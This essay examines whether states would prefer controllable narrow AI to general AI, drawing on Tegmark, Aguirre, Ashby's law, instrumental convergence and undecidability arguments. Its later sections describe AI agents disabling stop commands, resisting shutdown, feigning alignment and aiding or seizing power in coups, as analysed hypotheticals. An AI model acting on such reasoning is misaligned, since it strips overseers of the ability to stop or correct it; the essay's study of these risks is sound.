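# Would a state choose controllable narrow AI over general AI, and does general AI resist control?

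## What "narrow", "general" and "controllable" mean

A government can acquire artificial intelligence (AI) as many separate systems that each do one job, or as a single system that does most of those jobs. The questions are whether a state that values stability would choose the separate systems, and whether general AI resists control, which is the usual reason for expecting that choice.

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, is a narrow AI that predicts the structures of proteins. Large language models such as GPT-4 and Claude are general AI, able to write text, produce software, analyse images and answer questions on almost any subject. People who argue about which sort a state would want use "narrow", "general" and "controllable" in different senses, and some of those senses decide the answer before any evidence is considered.

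### Narrow AI, general-purpose models and AGI

A narrow AI system is built for one task or a small family of tasks, and its developers have to retrain it before it can do anything else. A general-purpose model handles many kinds of task without such retraining. An arsenal of narrow systems is a collection of them that a state uses in place of one general system.

A model's training task does not always show whether the model is narrow or general. A language model starts by learning one task, predicting the next word, and some people have called it narrow for that reason. The physicist Anthony Aguirre rejects the label in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay that urges governments to block the most powerful general systems. He argues that predicting text well takes so many different abilities that a model trained on this one task becomes surprisingly general.

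Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that is far more capable than people at almost all of them. Some definitions of AGI are much stricter than others. Aguirre's "full" AGI performs at or above the level of top human experts in nearly everything, a standard that no individual human meets. He also mentions leaked documents in which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI, for a contract, as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion.

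### Generality, capability and autonomy

Aguirre separates autonomy, generality and intelligence, because a general system can be weak and a capable one can do nothing until someone asks it a question. Autonomy is independence of action, generality is breadth of scope, and intelligence, his word for capability, is competence at cognitive tasks. He places AGI where all three are high.

The *Engineering the future* chapter of Keep The Future Human gives an example of each property alone. The pairs come from Aguirre's proposal for liability law, which would hold developers to the strictest liability for systems with all three properties and to lighter rules for systems that lack one.

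| Autonomous | General | Highly capable | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | a bot that bids in auctions |
| no | yes | no | a small language model |
| no | no | yes | AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program |
| yes | yes | no | a trustworthy personal assistant of limited ability |
| yes | no | yes | a self-driving car |
| no | yes | yes | an "oracle": a strong model that answers questions and takes no actions |
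| yes | yes | yes | AGI; in March 2025 Aguirre knew of no example except human beings |

AlphaGo does not fit its row well. Aguirre describes the bidding bot and the small language model by the two properties each lacks, but he calls AlphaGo "capable but narrow and very controllable", listing controllability where low autonomy should be. AlphaGo picks its own moves without human guidance, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) profiles it as one of four AI agents. It could equally go beside the self-driving car. Its scope and surroundings make it easy to control, because its moves affect nothing beyond a Go board.

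Aguirre uses three dimensions, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four: autonomy, generality, the complexity of a system's goals, and efficacy, which is roughly its power to affect its surroundings. They define autonomy as the "capacity to perform actions without external direction or control", where "control" means step-by-step guidance. Autonomy in this sense is different from controllability, which concerns how a system responds when it is given instructions. A self-driving car needs no step-by-step guidance, but its passenger may still be able to stop it.

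Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collect seven definitions of "agent" from computer science. The loosest, from a 1995 textbook by Russell and Norvig, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it, including a thermostat. A stricter one, from Shavit and colleagues in 2023, requires actions that keep contributing to goals over an extended period, without anyone specifying the behaviour in advance. Disputes about control nearly always concern the stricter kind, an AI system that pursues goals over many steps with little supervision.

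In early 2025 Aguirre wrote that autonomy lagged behind the other two properties, but that has changed quickly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), by lead writers Casper, Mindermann and Galeev with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that deployment of agents rose sharply during 2025 and that agents are becoming more autonomous, capable and widely applicable at the same time. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) includes Aguirre's combination of all three properties among the published accounts of how people could lose control of AI. A government choosing a general system today is therefore choosing something near the last row of the table, and comparing a chess program with a passive chatbot no longer describes its options well.

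### Control

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that writers on loss of control rarely define control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, nobody controls a plan to travel faster than light, because physics rules it out. A person who hopes to win a fair lottery isn't in control either, because they may succeed but can't do so reliably. Nor does humanity control the sunrise, because it would happen anyway.

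They distinguish the entity that sets a goal, such as a person, a company or a state, from the system that the entity uses to reach it. Control then has four aspects:

- The entity can set goals, and can drop or replace them when they fail or stop being useful.
- The system has a working control loop. It senses its surroundings, decides what to do and intervenes, then senses again to find out what the intervention changed.
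- The system has requisite variety, the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's term for having enough different responses to offset the disturbances it meets.
- The goals of its parts align with the goals of the whole. A delivery company depends on drivers who want to reach the right addresses on time. Whether those drivers also want to learn the guitar makes no difference to it.

Chin and colleagues define control with a function, f(g, s), which takes a goal g and a system s and returns "yes" if g is plausible and s has a high chance of achieving it. An entity is in control of g if it has at least one system s available for which f(g, s) = yes. Control of one goal therefore does not guarantee control of another, even when the second is part of the first. For example, a shepherd with a dog can move a flock across a hill without directing every sheep at every moment.

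This account concerns people's control over outcomes, which is different from control over an AI system. Either can exist without the other. Chin and colleagues hold that humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. They also give the reverse example of courts losing control of their work because they are swamped by AI-generated fake evidence, even though no AI has gained control of anything. Stability is an outcome, but the claim that a government seeking it would choose narrow AI concerns only the behaviour of the systems that government owns.

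Controllability, in that smaller sense, is how reliably the people responsible for a system can direct, correct, limit and stop it. In Chin and colleagues' terms, it is control of one particular goal, namely that the system does what those people tell it to do and stops when told to. It comes in degrees, and it depends on who is trying to control the system, since a model that obeys its developer perfectly may be well outside the control of a ministry that rents it.

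Loss of control means that the people responsible for a system can no longer reliably predict, steer or stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for cases in which general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. That definition suits a report about general-purpose AI, but not a comparison with narrow AI, because it excludes narrow systems however badly they fail.

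### Alignment and oversight

Alignment is the match between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intend. It affects control but is not the same thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats misalignment as making loss of control more likely, and Chin and colleagues make alignment one of their four conditions. An operator who can cut the power has control of even a badly misaligned model for as long as its computer stays isolated, but a model that nobody can switch off is not under control even if it is well aligned.

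Control also depends on whose intentions the system matches. Aguirre describes a spectrum from "obedient" AI, which is loyal to its user, to "sovereign" AI, which follows its own goals and constraints while acting broadly in the interest of humanity. A sovereign system could be aligned with humanity and still refuse a minister's order. For a state that wants to stay in charge, that is a control problem that better alignment with humanity would not remove.

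In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control of an AI system from oversight, which governments often speak of as though it guaranteed control. They define control as measures that act before or during a system's operation, at the level where the system does its work, to prevent failures. Oversight, in their definition, either reviews what the system has done or operates at the level of policy and management. For example, the limits on altitude, speed and weather within which pilots may use automatic flight guidance are a control, while accident reports, liability for harm and the right to appeal an automated decision are oversight.

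Their distinction between control and oversight does not exactly match the one between "before" and "after". They class red-teaming, in which people attack a system before release to find its faults, as oversight, because somebody still needs a control to act on the faults it finds. The distinction can also depend on how managers draw the boundaries of the system. A human inspector at the end of an automated production line oversees the machines if the inspector and the machines count as separate systems, but the inspection is part of the system's control if they count as one.

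A system can be controlled without a person watching it. Fuel injectors work too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers control them by setting limits in advance. A person who merely approves what a computer has already decided may add very little control. Manheim and Homewood count training a language model to refuse harmful requests as a control. If a user retrains the model to remove the refusals, the control existed but has failed. A state could have useful audits, incident reports and inquiries and still have no way to stop a system in time.

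### Tool AI and the definitional trap

Tool AI is AI meant to serve human users as an instrument. Writers disagree about whether "controllable" is part of the definition.

The physicist Max Tegmark, who wants countries to press ahead with tool AI and hold back AGI, defines tool AI as AI "that we can control" and that helps people accomplish specific goals. A commenter on his essay objected that the term usually means AI that is not an agent and, like a hammer, does nothing on its own. Tegmark's definition does not exclude agents, so one that works independently would count as a tool if someone could control it. The commenter suspected that "tool AI" had become a new name for safe or aligned AI.

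Tegmark replied that he meant the definition as a safety standard. Makers of drugs and aircraft must show that their products are safe enough before they sell them, and AI developers would likewise have to show, with numbers, that theirs are controllable. This is coherent as a rule for regulators, but it works badly as a description of a kind of technology that states might prefer. Under this definition, "states prefer tool AI to uncontrollable AI" means only that states prefer AI they can control to AI they cannot. Hardly any government would deny that, and it is difficult to imagine a purchase or a treaty that would count as evidence against it. Nor does the claim imply a preference for narrow systems, since AGI would count as tool AI if a company learned to control it.

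Aguirre's vocabulary has the same feature. His glossary describes tool AI as a combination of narrow AI, general-purpose AI at about human level, and "guaranteed control", where a guarantee means a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. He first defines narrow AI as AI that developers deliberately train for a particular task or small set of tasks. Shortly afterwards he rephrases this as AI that resembles conventional software in its predictability and range of operation. The rephrasing changes the definition, because it assumes much of what advocates of narrow systems have to prove.

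A narrow scope makes a system predictable in one way, which partly excuses treating "narrow" as if it meant "controllable". A chess program may find a move that no human foresaw, but it will only play chess. Knowing what a system will never attempt is still very different from being able to correct it when it does its own job badly. *Engineering the future* itself acknowledges that narrow systems may have weaknesses in unusual cases, some of which an adversary could exploit.

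The claim that states would prefer narrow AI is empirical only if "narrow" is defined by the range of tasks a system can do, without reference to control. The claim then has two parts, either of which could be false. The first is that systems with a small range of tasks are more controllable than systems with a large one. The second is that states care enough about the difference to give up the benefits of generality.

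European Union law shows that officials can distinguish narrow from general AI this way. According to the law firm Freshfields, the EU's guidelines do not treat a model limited to a narrow task, such as transcribing speech or sharpening images, as general-purpose, even if its developers used more computing power than the indicative threshold. A model below the threshold can still qualify if it competently performs a wide enough range of tasks. This test does not consider whether a model can be controlled, but the European Commission separately lists loss of control among the risks that providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce.

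### What it means for a state to prefer something

"A state prefers narrow AI" can be a claim about what its leaders say, what would serve its interests, or what its agencies buy and build, and these can differ. Aguirre thinks that nations in the AI race publicly cite economic and scientific leadership while privately regarding AGI as a possible military revolution on the scale of nuclear weapons. Tegmark argues from interests that the United States and China would each hold back from uncontrollable AGI for their own sake once their leaders understood the stakes. His argument could be sound even if both governments were currently doing the opposite. Procurement is harder to fake than a speech, but it can also be ambiguous because a state's ministries, armed forces and agencies have their own goals. A defence ministry may order general-purpose agents in the same month that its head of government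 promises to keep AI under human control.

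## The case that a state seeking stability would choose narrow systems

Max Tegmark makes the most direct argument that a state would hold back from general AI, and it is an argument about the state's own interests. Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, was replying to supporters of an "entente", in which the United States and its allies would build powerful AI fast enough to gain a military lead over China. His reasoning has four steps:

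1. Rulers want to keep control of their countries.
2. AI that people can control will provide almost everything that rulers want from AI.
3. Nobody knows how to make AGI obey, and companies will probably build it before anybody finds out.
4. A government that understands this will keep AGI out of its country and build controllable tools instead, whatever its rivals do.

A government doesn't need good intentions to want control over AI. In a reply to readers, Tegmark writes that neither the United States nor the Chinese Communist Party has an interest in letting one of its own country's companies disempower it. He also says that today's military AI is tool AI because military leaders don't want to lose control of their technology. He cites no weapons or contracts, so this is an inference from what commanders want, but a reasonable one, since a weapon that might attack its owner is worth little.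 However, the inference is only about control, and his definition of tool AI doesn't require a system to be narrow.

Tegmark thinks AGI would currently add little to benefits such as medical research, self-driving cars, cleaner energy and customised education, and that waiting a couple of decades for it would be worthwhile. One reader replied that this seemed very unlikely if language models, and agents built from them, did not count as tools. An AI tutor for every school subject, for example, would probably run on a general-purpose model. Some of these benefits may therefore come from systems that are controllable but not narrow, and a state that gave up all general-purpose models would lose more than Tegmark allows for.

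Tegmark says developers mostly train language models not to say bad things, which is different from training them not to want bad things. He also expects the first AGI to be a hybrid that connects language models to long-term memory, databases and other software. He considers research on controlling such hybrids extremely primitive.

He therefore proposes that each country forbid the release of AGI until its makers meet his numerical safety standards. His examples are jet engines, which have less than a 0.0001% chance of failing per hour, and nuclear reactors, which have less than a 0.0001% chance of a meltdown per year. Countries adopted rules like these for their own benefit, and he expects them to do the same with AI. He told Euronews in *Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race* (Davies, 2024) that Americans would adopt standards "not to appease China, but simply for their own purposes".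 Once the United States and China both had standards, they would have a shared reason to press other countries to adopt them.

### Beijing without a rival

Tegmark went further in a CNBC interview, reprinted in Newsio's *China's AI balancing act*. He said the Chinese government would have an incentive not to build AGI even if the United States did not exist, because it wants to stay in control. On this view, the incentive comes from the state's own interests rather than from a bargain with a rival.

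Tegmark's evidence is a second-hand anecdote. He says Elon Musk told him that he had met Chinese officials in early 2023 and warned them that a superintelligence, not the Communist Party, would end up controlling China. By this account, the officials reacted strongly, some of them had never considered the possibility, and China issued its first AI regulations less than a month later. CNBC sought comment from China's foreign ministry and, through Tesla, from Musk, but its article includes no confirmation from either.

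The detail about the regulations is wrong. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) describes three Chinese AI regulations, and those on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media came before the draft rule on generative AI. The draft required training data and outputs to be "true and accurate", and developers had to file details of their algorithms with the government. These requirements are controls on information, so even if Musk's warning did speed up the rule, that would not show that Beijing wanted to avoid AGI.

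Kendra Schaefer, a partner at the consultancy Trivium China, told CNBC that she would not count on fear of losing power to make China limit its AI. She said similar predictions about the internet had all proved false. She expects China to try to dominate AGI while restricting what it may do at home. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, also reports that both governments see leadership in AI as central to their economic and military power. Schaefer's forecast is a problem for Tegmark's argument because it starts from the same motive. A party determined to stay in power might build a general system and restrict its use.

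### Aguirre's national limits

Anthony Aguirre agrees with Tegmark's conclusion but has a more detailed plan. In Keep The Future Human, he argues that nuclear physics does not need an AI physicist, because the world already has physicists, who could do more with better tools. He admits that cures for diseases would take longer without AGI and considers this a real drawback. He still prefers to wait, because a society can build AGI later, once somebody has shown how to do it safely, but may never get a second chance if it rushes.

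Aguirre proposes an "Apollo project" for controllable systems, which would give national security officials something to build in the meantime. The government would fund security features on chips, provably secure software, and mathematical proofs that an AI system has a working off-switch. This would appeal to a state because governments have long experience of building secure systems, whereas an AGI race would only decide "which nation superintelligence gets first".

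The limits would work through hardware. Aguirre (2025) explains in *How to not build AGI* that the most powerful models need huge numbers of specialised chips, which are scarce and easy to count. A chip could carry a licence for a fixed amount of computation and stop working if nobody renewed the licence. He proposes that countries cap the total computation that goes into any model's output at 10^27 operations, more than any model had used as of early 2025, and cap its running speed at 10^20 operations per second.

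Aguirre relies less than Tegmark on each country acting alone. Developers can usually avoid a local ban by moving abroad, so he wants the United States and China to decide independently against superintelligence and then reach an agreement they can verify and enforce. A state with no rivals could rely on its own ban, whereas in a world of many states, a national ban protects a government from its own companies but not from an uncontrolled system built elsewhere.

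### Dominance through narrow AI

Tegmark and Aguirre mostly promise prosperity. In 2018 Alexey Turchin, who studies global catastrophic risks, considered whether narrow AI could also let a state dominate every other country. He assumed that nobody could make a self-improving superintelligence safe and that countries would not agree to stop trying to build one. The intelligence service of a nuclear power, most likely the United States or China, might then combine narrow systems for surveillance, codebreaking, cyberattack and military planning. These systems would get their strength from the state's data, money and weapons, and would not need general intelligence.

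Turchin's historical model was the machine that helped Britain break Germany's Enigma cipher in the Second World War. It gave the Allies an advantage, and they could tell this because Germany did not switch to harder codes. In his scenario, a state with a comparable lead in AI takes over the world, sets up a surveillance system called "AI Police" to find unauthorised research, and then bans advanced AI or develops it slowly.

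Turchin did not recommend any of this. He warned that a state that overestimated its lead could start a world war, and that success might produce a totalitarian or thoroughly corrupt world government. His scenario is useful against the claim that narrow AI could never satisfy a great power's ambitions, but it is a strange plan for a ruler who wants stability. He also assumed that narrow AI was advancing while AGI lagged behind, which was a fair description in 2018 but is no longer true.

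### Ministers and palace guards

"Dictators and Their Viziers" (2011), by Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, presents a theory of why rulers turn down ability for the sake of safety, although it concerns people rather than AI. The political scientist Gehlbach calls it the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies.

In the model, a dictator appoints a minister, or vizier, whom plotters may try to win over. A competent vizier is good at judging which plots are likely to succeed, which makes him useful while he is loyal but also helps him choose when to change sides. A less competent vizier can't tell a strong plot from a weak one, so treason is a worse gamble for him. The dictator can't easily buy loyalty, because he may break his promises once he is safe, and he can punish a traitor only if he survives the plot. He therefore appoints a mediocre vizier, especially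 if his own position is weak. One of the two economists later called this a "toy model" in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), saying that it gives a rough idea of how things work but is not useful for precise forecasts.

Egorov and Sonin do not discuss AI, and treating a general system as a competent vizier is only an analogy. The analogy has some appeal because a system that understands politics and security might recognise when disobedience would succeed, unlike a program that predicts protein structures. Gehlbach and two colleagues have been working on a newer model in which the dictator's right-hand man can attempt a coup to replace him. That model is also about people, but it is closer to the fear of an AI takeover.

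The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in a Spotmedia interview, *AI is not all good news for dictators*, that dictatorships are far more vulnerable than democracies to takeover by an algorithm. An AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press. If Harari is right, a dictator has more reason than a president to be wary of a very capable system.

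Rulers also guard against coups by dividing their forces, as Saudi Arabia has long done by keeping a National Guard separate from its army. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) notes that a few battalions have been enough for a coup when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. That is harder when those forces have separate commanders. The paper applies a similar idea to AI, recommending that governments buy military AI from several providers and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup.

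An arsenal of narrow systems looks a little like a divided guard, though they don't make that comparison. They want to protect the state from people who would misuse AI, including its own leader. Their advice doesn't favour narrow AI, since a government could follow it by buying general-purpose models from several companies.

Davidson and colleagues also give a good reason to doubt the analogy with viziers. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. Sufficiently advanced AI systems that are loyal to one person could replace them. If a ruler could get both ability and loyalty from the same system, the ruler would no longer have to trade one for the other, and a general system would be more useful than a narrow one.

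But the ruler would have to be sure of that loyalty. Davidson and colleagues warn that the head of an AI company could have its systems build successors that are secretly loyal to him, and that each generation could pass this loyalty to the next. A ruler who bought such a system would again have to worry about a vizier, in this case the company's chief executive. Davidson and colleagues also describe coups carried out with AI that only pretends to be aligned, which might succeed until the AI seized power for itself. The vizier analogy therefore holds as long as rulers cannot verify whom a capable system serves.

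### An illustrative calculation

Invented numbers show how the parts of the argument fit together. Suppose that narrow AI is worth 60 to a state and general AI is worth 100. Losing control of either costs 1,000. The chance of losing control is 1% with narrow AI and p with general AI. The expected values are:

- narrow AI: 60 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 50
- general AI: 100 − 1,000p

The state does better with narrow AI when 100 − 1,000p is less than 50, which means when p is more than 5%. In general, the threshold equals the risk from narrow AI plus the extra benefit of general AI divided by the cost of losing control. Here that is 1% + 40/1,000. Changing one number at a time gives:

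| Change to the example | Narrow AI is better when p exceeds |
|---|---|
| none | 5% |
| narrow AI is worth 90 | 2% |
| narrow AI is worth 20 | 9% |
| losing control costs 200 | 21% |
| losing control costs 5,000 | 1.8% |
| the risk with narrow AI is 4% | 8% |

A state can therefore fear losing control and still choose general AI if it thinks the risk is small or narrow systems are poor substitutes. The case for narrow AI is also weaker if a large collection of separate systems is itself hard to control.

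The threshold is far looser than the safety standards Tegmark wants. Even if narrow AI carried no risk, the harm from losing control would have to exceed 40 million, rather than 1,000, before a one-in-a-million risk outweighed an extra benefit of 40. Tegmark might well accept a figure that large, because he thinks losing control of AGI could mean human extinction. A ruler who cares mainly about staying in office would count the loss as smaller, and so could sensibly accept risks that Tegmark's regulators would forbid.

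### Objections to the argument

Different parts of a state can face different losses from the same decision. If a defence ministry enjoyed all the benefits of general AI but bore only a tenth of the harm from losing control, its threshold would be 41%, while the threshold for the state as a whole would still be 5%. A strong leader could overrule the ministry, but would probably depend on its experts to estimate the risk. Turchin raised a related worry that officials in corrupt governments take risks for private gain and leave the public with the losses.

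Rulers may also misjudge p. A leader who puts it at 2% expects general AI to be worth 80 and chooses it. If p is really 10%, general AI has an expected value of zero, and narrow AI would have given 50. Tegmark accepts that leaders have not yet understood the stakes and blames a disinformation campaign like those that defended tobacco and leaded petrol. He may be right, but then a government that builds AGI does not refute him, since he can reply that its leaders were misinformed. No one can yet measure p for systems that do not exist, and a leader might just as easily put it too high.

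The strongest objection is that disobedient machines are only one threat to stability. Rulers also fear revolts, coups and foreign enemies, and general AI might help against all of these. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) starts from the idea that free societies survive in a "narrow corridor" between a state that is too strong and one that is too weak. AGI could push a country out of this corridor on either side. It could create a "despotic Leviathan" by giving the state much greater powers of surveillance and control, or an "absent Leviathan" if companies and other groups gained so much from AGI that the state lost its authority.

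An autocrat may want general AI because of the despotic outcome. Suppose that general AI made a coup or revolt five percentage points less likely than narrow AI would, and that losing power this way also counted as a loss of 1,000. General AI would then be worth another 50, and the threshold would rise from 5% to 10%. Insecure rulers, who have the most to fear from a capable vizier, would also gain the most from a loyal AI.

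Fear of a world with no authority strong enough to keep order gives a ruler a reason to keep AGI from everyone else, but not a reason to go without it. *Whether governments will control AGI is important*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that governments will want to control AGI to the extent that they believe in its potential. Tegmark's argument rules out a state seeking AGI for itself only if control is impossible or too unlikely to be worth the risk. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on its third step, that nobody knows how to make AGI obey.

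Finally, an arsenal that keeps a ruler secure may be very bad for the people under it. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2019) cites China's use of AI-powered technology in Xinjiang and Tibet as an example of surveillance by an authoritarian state. Recognising faces is a narrow task, and a controllable system that does it can still help to repress millions of people. Aguirre lists governments that use AI to hold on to power among the dangers that would remain without AGI. Such an arsenal may not be safe for the ruler either. According to Deccan Herald's *Will AI shape our political future*, a review of Harari's book *Nexus*, Harari thinks a total surveillance system would have so much power that it could sometimes act against the autocrat who built it.

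## The argument that general systems resist simple control

Tegmark says that nobody knows how to make AGI obey, which could mean only that researchers need more time. Other writers make the stronger claim that a sufficiently general or capable system resists control by nature. Their reasons differ widely and do not all apply to the same systems.

### Requisite variety

The oldest argument rests on the law behind requisite variety, which Ashby published in 1956. He studied regulators, meaning anything that keeps an outcome steady while disturbances push it off course, such as a thermostat in a draughty house. His law limits how steady a regulator can keep the outcome:

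H(outcomes) ≥ H(disturbances) − H(responses)

H is entropy, a measure of variety in bits. For n equally likely possibilities, H is log₂ n. Suppose a regulator faces eight equally likely disturbances (3 bits) and has four responses (at most 2 bits). The outcomes must then have at least 3 − 2 = 1 bit of variety, so at least two different outcomes are possible.

Counting gives the same answer if no response produces the same outcome for two different disturbances. Any one outcome can arise from at most four disturbances, one for each response, so eight disturbances produce at least two outcomes. For example, suppose the disturbances are numbered 0 to 7, the responses are numbered 0 to 3, and the outcome is the disturbance minus the response. The regulator can produce an outcome of 0 for disturbances 0 to 3 and an outcome of 4 for disturbances 4 to 7, but it cannot produce the same outcome for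 all eight.

In the AI version of this argument, the system's behaviour is the disturbance and its operators are the regulator. Unlike a chess program, a general-purpose agent can write software, send messages and move money, so its operators cannot prepare a separate response to everything it might do. If the system is also more capable than they are, it will presumably have more possible actions than they have responses.

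The weak point is the condition about responses. A working off switch produces the same result, "off", whatever the agent was doing. That one response reduces eight disturbances to a single outcome, so operators with such a switch do not need to match the agent's variety. Similarly, a bank can block every payment above a limit without knowing what each one was for.

An off switch lets operators stop a system but not direct or correct it, and if the system runs an electricity grid, turning it off may be as bad as the fault. Chin and colleagues count reaction time and reach as part of a controller's variety, so a switch that people press too late, or that stops one copy while others run elsewhere, does not send every state to "off". Even if the switch works, people may not dare to use it. The chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* from Keep the Future Human predicts that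 people will hand over so many decisions to AI that they can no more turn it off than they can turn off the internet or the oil companies.

Ashby's law therefore doesn't settle whether people can control a general system. That depends on whether the switch keeps working, including when the system can interfere with it.

### Instrumental convergence

An agent could have a reason to interfere with its off switch even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as acquiring resources and staying switched on, because those means help with almost any goal. Keep the Future Human compares this to companies, which set out to make a profit and end up seeking political influence and secrecy.

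Suppose a tax office gives an AI agent 1,000 returns to process, and the agent's only goal is to finish as many as it can. After it has finished 600, its operator orders it to stop. The agent would finish all 1,000 if it disabled the stop command and kept working, but only 600 if it obeyed, so resisting would serve its goal better.

The answer can change if a failed attempt to resist leaves the agent worse off. Suppose the operator would then delete all the agent's work. If resistance succeeds with probability q, it is worth 1,000q on average, which is more than 600 only when q is above 60%. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar assumption in *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, that an AI will attempt a takeover only if it has a realistic chance of success. This makes weak agents a poor guide to how strong ones will behave. An agent that obeys because q is 10% might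 stop obeying once it is capable enough to raise q to 90%, even if its goals haven't changed.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith thinks losing control of an agent differs in kind from an ordinary technical failure. He points out that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, while a capable agent whose goals conflicted with people's would work against anyone trying to stop it. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann add in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) that people's power to disable a misaligned AGI gives it a reason to disempower them.

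Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If its goal ranks the ten outcomes at random, it will favour resisting shutdown 90% of the time. Mathematicians have proved more general versions of this result, but developers do not choose goals at random, so the 90% is not a forecast for real systems. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that the idea that power is useful for most goals has some truth but may not predict much. Often nobody can say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. The prediction that an agent will seek power is firmer when it has a good chance of gaining near-total power.

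The argument also applies only to an agent that chooses its actions for their consequences. Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* distinguishes between the objective designers use to select a system and any goal the system itself has. Insects build complex societies without understanding what they are doing, and Ngo thinks AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, is probably similar. Such a system can be extremely good at its job and still have no reason to protect itself, because it doesn't represent shutdown as something that would stop it from doing that job.

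Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, expect that this will not last. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Problem* that superintelligence is very likely to be goal-oriented, because solving problems over a long period is much the same as pursuing a goal. This seems right for an agent that works for weeks, since it has to notice obstacles and get round them. It is less clear that the agent must treat its operator's stop command as an obstacle, and some researchers are trying to design agents that do not.

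The argument mostly does not apply to narrow systems because they have so little information about the world. A Go program has no information about the computer it runs on or the person who could unplug it, while a language model is trained on a great deal of text about both. Broad training gives an agent the information that it can be shut down, but to resist, the agent also needs a goal that shutdown would frustrate and enough freedom to act.

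### Undecidability

Operators worried about resistance would like to check a system before running it. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues proved in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that no test can do this for every possible program. Their proof uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can correctly tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

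The proof shows that a perfect test for harm would also solve Turing's problem:

1. Suppose somebody has a test that takes any program and input, and always answers correctly whether running them would harm people.
2. Choose any program P and input x. The aim is to find out whether P stops when it runs on x.
3. Write a new program that first runs P on x in isolation, where P can't hurt anybody, and then does something harmful.
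4. The new program reaches its harmful step only if P stops. The test for harm therefore reveals whether P stops.
5. Turing proved that no program can answer that question in every case, so the perfect test for harm cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence because a superintelligence could presumably run any program. A guarantee covering everything it might do would therefore have to cover every program.

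The proof rules out a test that gives the right answer for every program, but people can still prove that a particular program is safe, especially if its programmers wrote it with that goal in mind. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that counts to ten and then stops will stop. A cautious checker can approve the programs it can prove safe and reject all the others, including some harmless ones. The Linux operating system already does this when users ask it to run small programs inside its core, in a format called eBPF. A verifier has to establish that each program will finish and will touch only the memory it is allowed to use. Linux refuses to load any program that fails, so programmers learn to write code that passes.

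Turing's theorem also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer with one gigabyte has 2^8,000,000,000 possible states, so a program running on it without outside input must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state. In principle, this makes it possible to find out whether the program stops, but no computer could ever search that many states. Today's AI is hard to check for more ordinary reasons. A large language model consists of billions of numbers that come from training rather than from a programmer's design, and nobody has a mathematical definition of "harm" to check them against, so proving that a model will never hurt anyone is far harder than proving that a switch cuts the power.

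The proof also has little to do with intelligence. An ordinary laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, and governments buy laptops even though no test can predict everything that people will make them do.

Other impossibility arguments also set a very high standard for control. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* lists incomputability among five limits on "complete control", which it defines as fully predictable behaviour and total adherence to safety requirements. *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, takes "long term" safety to mean, in practice, more than a thousand years. No government has controlled its own army that completely or planned that far ahead. A state choosing between narrow and general AI needs to know how likely it is to lose control, but a proof that the risk can't be zero doesn't establish whether it is one in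 a billion or one in two.

### Four ways to follow an order

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that people cannot fully control advanced AI. Part of his case is a distinction between four kinds of control, which he illustrates with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop.

| Kind of control | How the system treats orders | What the car does |
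|---|---|---|
| Explicit | follows them literally | stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway |
| Implicit | applies common sense | stops at the first safe place |
| Intention-based | works out what the person probably wants | drives to a rest stop, because the passenger probably needs a toilet |
| Delegated | acts on its own view of what is good for the person, without waiting for orders | stops at a gym, because the passenger could use the exercise |

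Yampolskiy calls intention-based control "aligned" control. Risto Uuk and colleagues renamed it in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* to avoid confusion with alignment in general.

Each row of the table gives the car more freedom than the row above it. A car that follows orders literally is dangerous because people give careless orders. A car that decides everything for itself may be very safe, but its passenger is no longer in charge. Yampolskiy concludes that developers have to trade safety against control. Chatbots already show this trade-off on a small scale. Keep the Future Human points out that ChatGPT's refusal to help a user mix a poison is probably good for the world, but it also means the software didn't do what its user told it to do.

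He also argues briefly that perfect explicit control is impossible. A system cannot follow the order "Disobey me", because obeying would mean disobeying. This is true but not very worrying. A soldier couldn't follow the order either, and an officer wouldn't treat a request to clarify it as mutiny.

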